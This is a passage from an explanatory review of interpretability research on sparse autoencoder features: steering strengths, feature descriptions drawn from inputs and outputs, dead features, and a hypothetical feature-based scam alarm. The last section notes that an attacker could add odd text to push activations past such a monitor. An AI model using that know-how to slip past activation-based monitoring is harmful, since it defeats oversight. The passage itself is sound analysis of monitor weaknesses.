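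Suppose a later layer starts to steer the text towards San Francisco when the activations of these three features add up to 25. In a real sentence about the bridge, the activations might be 10, 8 and 7. In the soup recipe, the bridge feature has to reach 25 alone, which is 2.5 times its maximum. If the suspicion is right, clamping all three features at values from the dataset should work as well as clamping one far outside its range.

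A large push may also have considerable effects on features that the researcher didn't mean to change, even if a small push has none. If another feature's encoder weights have a dot product of 0.2 with $d$, a push of 10 raises that feature's value before ReLU by 2, which its negative bias may cancel. A push of 100 raises it by 20, which could be more than any dataset example produces.

Clamping also changes how long a feature stays active. A feature that normally fires on one token in a thousand becomes active on every token, which is unusual even at an activation well within its range. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that strong steering with ordinary SAEs commonly produces repeated tokens. Its own SAEs contain features trained to stay active over whole passages, and these tolerate a wider range of steering strengths. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation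 Difference* (2025) also finds that constant steering often causes repetition or wrong answers. It reduces the strength from token to token to make the output more stable.

A successful clamp at ten times a feature's maximum doesn't extend its activation range, which includes only values that inputs can produce. Optimised text in *ContextBench* reached an average activation ratio of 3.11 under a loose fluency limit, so many steering experiments probably use values that no known text reaches. An SAE feature clamped to −2 times its maximum is certainly outside its range, because ReLU never returns a negative number.

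The multiple also depends on the dataset used to measure the maximum. By the earlier estimate, scanning 500 million tokens would raise Neuronpedia's maximum by about half for a feature active on one token in a thousand. A clamp at twice the original maximum would then be only 1.3 times the new one. Steering at "2×" may therefore mean quite different strengths in two papers.

### How the effect changes with strength

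Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, varied the steering strength in three small chat models. They added $c\,d$ to the internal vector at every token and scaled $c$ to the vector's usual length instead of the feature's maximum activation.

The top examples for one feature in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, show an AI system disclaiming human qualities. When asked about itself, the unsteered model gave such a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers. Steering the feature at $c = 1{,}000$ produced no disclaimers, although its label would lead one to expect more of them with a stronger push. At $c = 500$, the model answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, but only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. Pushing a similar feature in Gemma 2 2B down by 200 replaced the disclaimer with a collective "we", and the text stayed coherent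 by every measure the researchers used.

A label can describe a feature's effect at one strength but not at another. Not every feature switches effects in this way. The effect of a Qwen feature for humans creating art changed steadily in one direction. Another, for metaphysical questions, seemed to switch effects, but only because the text had broken down. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then screened 50 Qwen features and found no further coherent switches. They attribute this to the text already being degenerate at the strengths where its style changed, so it is hard to tell how common such switches are.

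A push of 1,000 is larger than the internal vector the text produces, which has an average length of about 840 at the tokens Qwen writes. Adding the push at a right angle to a vector of that length makes it 1.56 times as long and turns it by 50 degrees.

The researchers compared feature directions with random ones to check whether any push of that size would have the same effect. They suppressed three features together, which changed the internal vector's length and angle about as much as pushing it by 1,000 along a random direction. With the features suppressed, the model filled recipes and instructions with placeholders instead of content in 7 of 72 texts, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions. The type of damage therefore depends on the direction, although the random pushes also damaged the text by reducing the variety of words.

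Suppressing any one of the three features at the same coefficient left the recipes and instructions intact. This fits the idea that related features work together, but suppressing all three together also made the push 1.91 times as long, which explains part of the difference.

Researchers can easily miss the point at which text starts to break down. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that the usual detectors, which look for loops and abnormal lengths, reported no broken text in some conditions where the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal. A safe range based only on those detectors could be too wide.

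*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, scored how much of the intended concept appeared in the text and how well the text followed the user's instruction. It clamped features to different multiples of their maximum. Oddly, small and large multiples had similar effects, both raising the concept score and lowering the instruction score. Together with the Qwen results, this is a good reason to test several strengths before assuming that more activation produces more of the same effect.

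### Descriptions from inputs and from outputs

A feature's activation can also be a poor predictor of its effect at ordinary strengths. On two prompts, Templeton and colleagues set each active feature to zero and measured how much the model's prediction changed. The size of the change had a correlation of only 0.12 with the feature's activation.

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) argue that a feature's description should cover both what activates the feature and how it affects the output. One feature in the paper activates on sentences about business competition but promotes words about war. Together, these two facts suggest that the feature relates to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither fact would suggest alone.

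They compared three ways of giving a language model the evidence for a description:

- MaxAct uses inputs that activate the feature strongly, as most labelling methods do.
- VocabProj multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens. The 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens indicate what the feature promotes or suppresses. This needs no input text.
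- TokenChange clamps the feature on 32 random passages and finds the tokens whose scores change most.

In the input-based test, a language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passes if the first five produce a higher average activation. If the feature stays at zero on all ten, the averages are equal and the description fails, so a pass rate below 50% doesn't mean the descriptions are worse than guessing.

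In the output-based test, Gur-Arieh and colleagues steer the model by clamping the feature while the model continues three short openings, such as "I think", and do the same for two other random features. A second language model then picks which of the three sets of texts fits the description, so random guessing is right 33% of the time. They clamp each feature at two positive and two negative values, chosen by how far they shift the model's next-token probabilities. This makes the effects comparable even if one feature needs a much higher activation than another. When they doubled the permitted shift, the scores were similar but more of the text degenerated, as when the model wrote "purchase" over and over for a feature about buying things.

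The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed each test, input-based first and output-based second:

| Source of the description | Gemma 2 2B, SAE on the main internal vector | Gemma 2 2B, SAE on the MLP layers | Llama 3.1 8B, SAE on the main internal vector | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| VocabProj | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
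| TokenChange | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
| All three, evidence pooled | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |
| All three, descriptions joined | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

(MLP layers are the parts of a language model that contain its neurons.)

MaxAct was the best single method on the input-based test in every column. For the Gemma features in the first column, its output score of 49.2% corresponds to a $k$ of 24%, compared with 35% for VocabProj and 50% for the joined descriptions. On Gemma's MLP features, MaxAct's output score is indistinguishable from guessing. A reader of those MLP labels would learn something about what activates a feature but almost nothing about the effect of steering with it.

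Gur-Arieh and colleagues write that the output-based methods did better on the output test for all models and feature types, but their figures don't fully support this. In the third column, MaxAct scores higher than VocabProj and ties with TokenChange. All three methods score about the same on the comparable features of GPT-2 Small. The case for combining the evidence is stronger. In Gemma's first column, pooling raises both scores by 8 to 10 points over the best single method, though the Llama neurons show no such gain in output score.

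The researchers compared MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions of 100 Gemma features. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features, covered different but complementary aspects for 23%, and had no clear relation for 13%. For the remaining 23%, the VocabProj description was more general. The comparison included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so the two kinds probably agree less often overall.

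A feature's effect on the output should also help in choosing which feature to steer with. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each feature two scores based on the tokens its direction promotes. The input score measures how well those tokens match the ones that activate the feature, and the output score measures how well they match the feature's effect on generated text. Features with high output scores were much better for steering, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even if they seemed relevant to the concept.

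### Features that appear dead

Whether an SAE feature counts as dead depends partly on the sample of text. A feature that never fires on Neuronpedia's sample for Gemma 2 2B probably fires less than about once per 1.6 million tokens of similar text, but it may still fire regularly on kinds of text the sample lacks.

Dead features have no top-activating examples, so MaxAct can't describe them, but VocabProj and TokenChange can. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used these two methods to look for inputs that activate 1,850 features listed as dead on Neuronpedia. For each feature, they had a language model write 150 sentences from the output-based descriptions, and they made another 1,450 sequences from the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses most.

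These inputs activated 491 features on the main internal vector (62%) and 85 on the MLP layers (9.1%), counting each feature that at least one input activated. These percentages imply about 1,730 features in total, slightly fewer than the stated sample. One revived feature has an output-based description about video games. A sentence about players' choices and branching stories activates it, and steering with it makes the model write about games.

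Most of the successful inputs were much stranger. In 73% of cases, the prompt was a single token after the marker that opens every text, while the written sentences revived only 12%. Neuronpedia's sample has 36,864 prompts, so at most about a seventh of the tokens in Gemma's vocabulary can appear directly after the marker. Some features may seem dead because they respond to a token only when it has no context. The sample does miss these kinds of input, but the gaps may matter little for ordinary text. Trying the same number of random tokens would show how much the output-based descriptions helped.

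Other features would stay dead even with more text. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* traces many cases to a few entries of the internal vector that are large on every input. For example, if these entries contribute −50 to a feature's value before ReLU and the rest of the input can add at most 10, the feature stays at zero on any text. Because it never activates, ordinary training doesn't adjust its direction, so steering with it means steering in an arbitrary direction. Subtracting the average internal vector before training eliminated dead features in every model the paper tested. A high share of dead features can therefore reflect either a fault in the SAE or a gap in the dataset.

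### An alarm based on dataset examples

Steering tests what a feature does once it is active, but a monitor depends on which inputs activate it. Even if clamping a feature for scam emails reliably makes the model write scam emails, the feature may stay inactive on many real ones.

Suppose a company labels a feature "scam emails" from its top examples. The highest activation in the dataset is 40, and the company sets an alarm at 20. On the dataset, this catches 90% of scams and raises ten false alarms per million messages. The company then applies the alarm to a million customer messages a day, 100 of which are scams:

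| Message | Number per day | Activation | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams like those in the dataset | 40 | usually 20 to 40 | 36 |
| Scams written as short texts from a relative | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Product lists pasted in an odd format | 500 | 60 | 500 |
| Everything else | about 999,400 | almost always below 20 | 10 |

Based on the dataset, the company would expect 100 alarms a day, 90 of them real. It gets 546 alarms, 36 of them real, and misses 64 of the 100 scams. The product lists also look like the most certain cases, because their activations are 50% higher than any in the dataset.

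No single threshold solves this. A threshold above 60 would exclude the product lists but also every real scam, and no threshold above zero would catch the texts from relatives. The company could send activations above 40 to a separate queue, since no examples support the label in that range. That would keep the product lists out of the main alarm, but someone would still have to check that queue, because an attacker could push a real scam into it by adding odd text.

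This example is an inference with invented numbers. The earlier experiments on optimised text and feature sensitivity support its two parts separately, but none of them tested an alarm on real traffic, so they don't show how often either error would occur. *Automating interpretability with agents* cites the sensitivity work as showing that most interpretable features respond poorly to similar text, but the average sensitivities Tian and colleagues measured in their main SAEs were all at least 0.85. Misses on the scale of this example would more likely come from kinds of scam the dataset lacks, which their test didn't cover.
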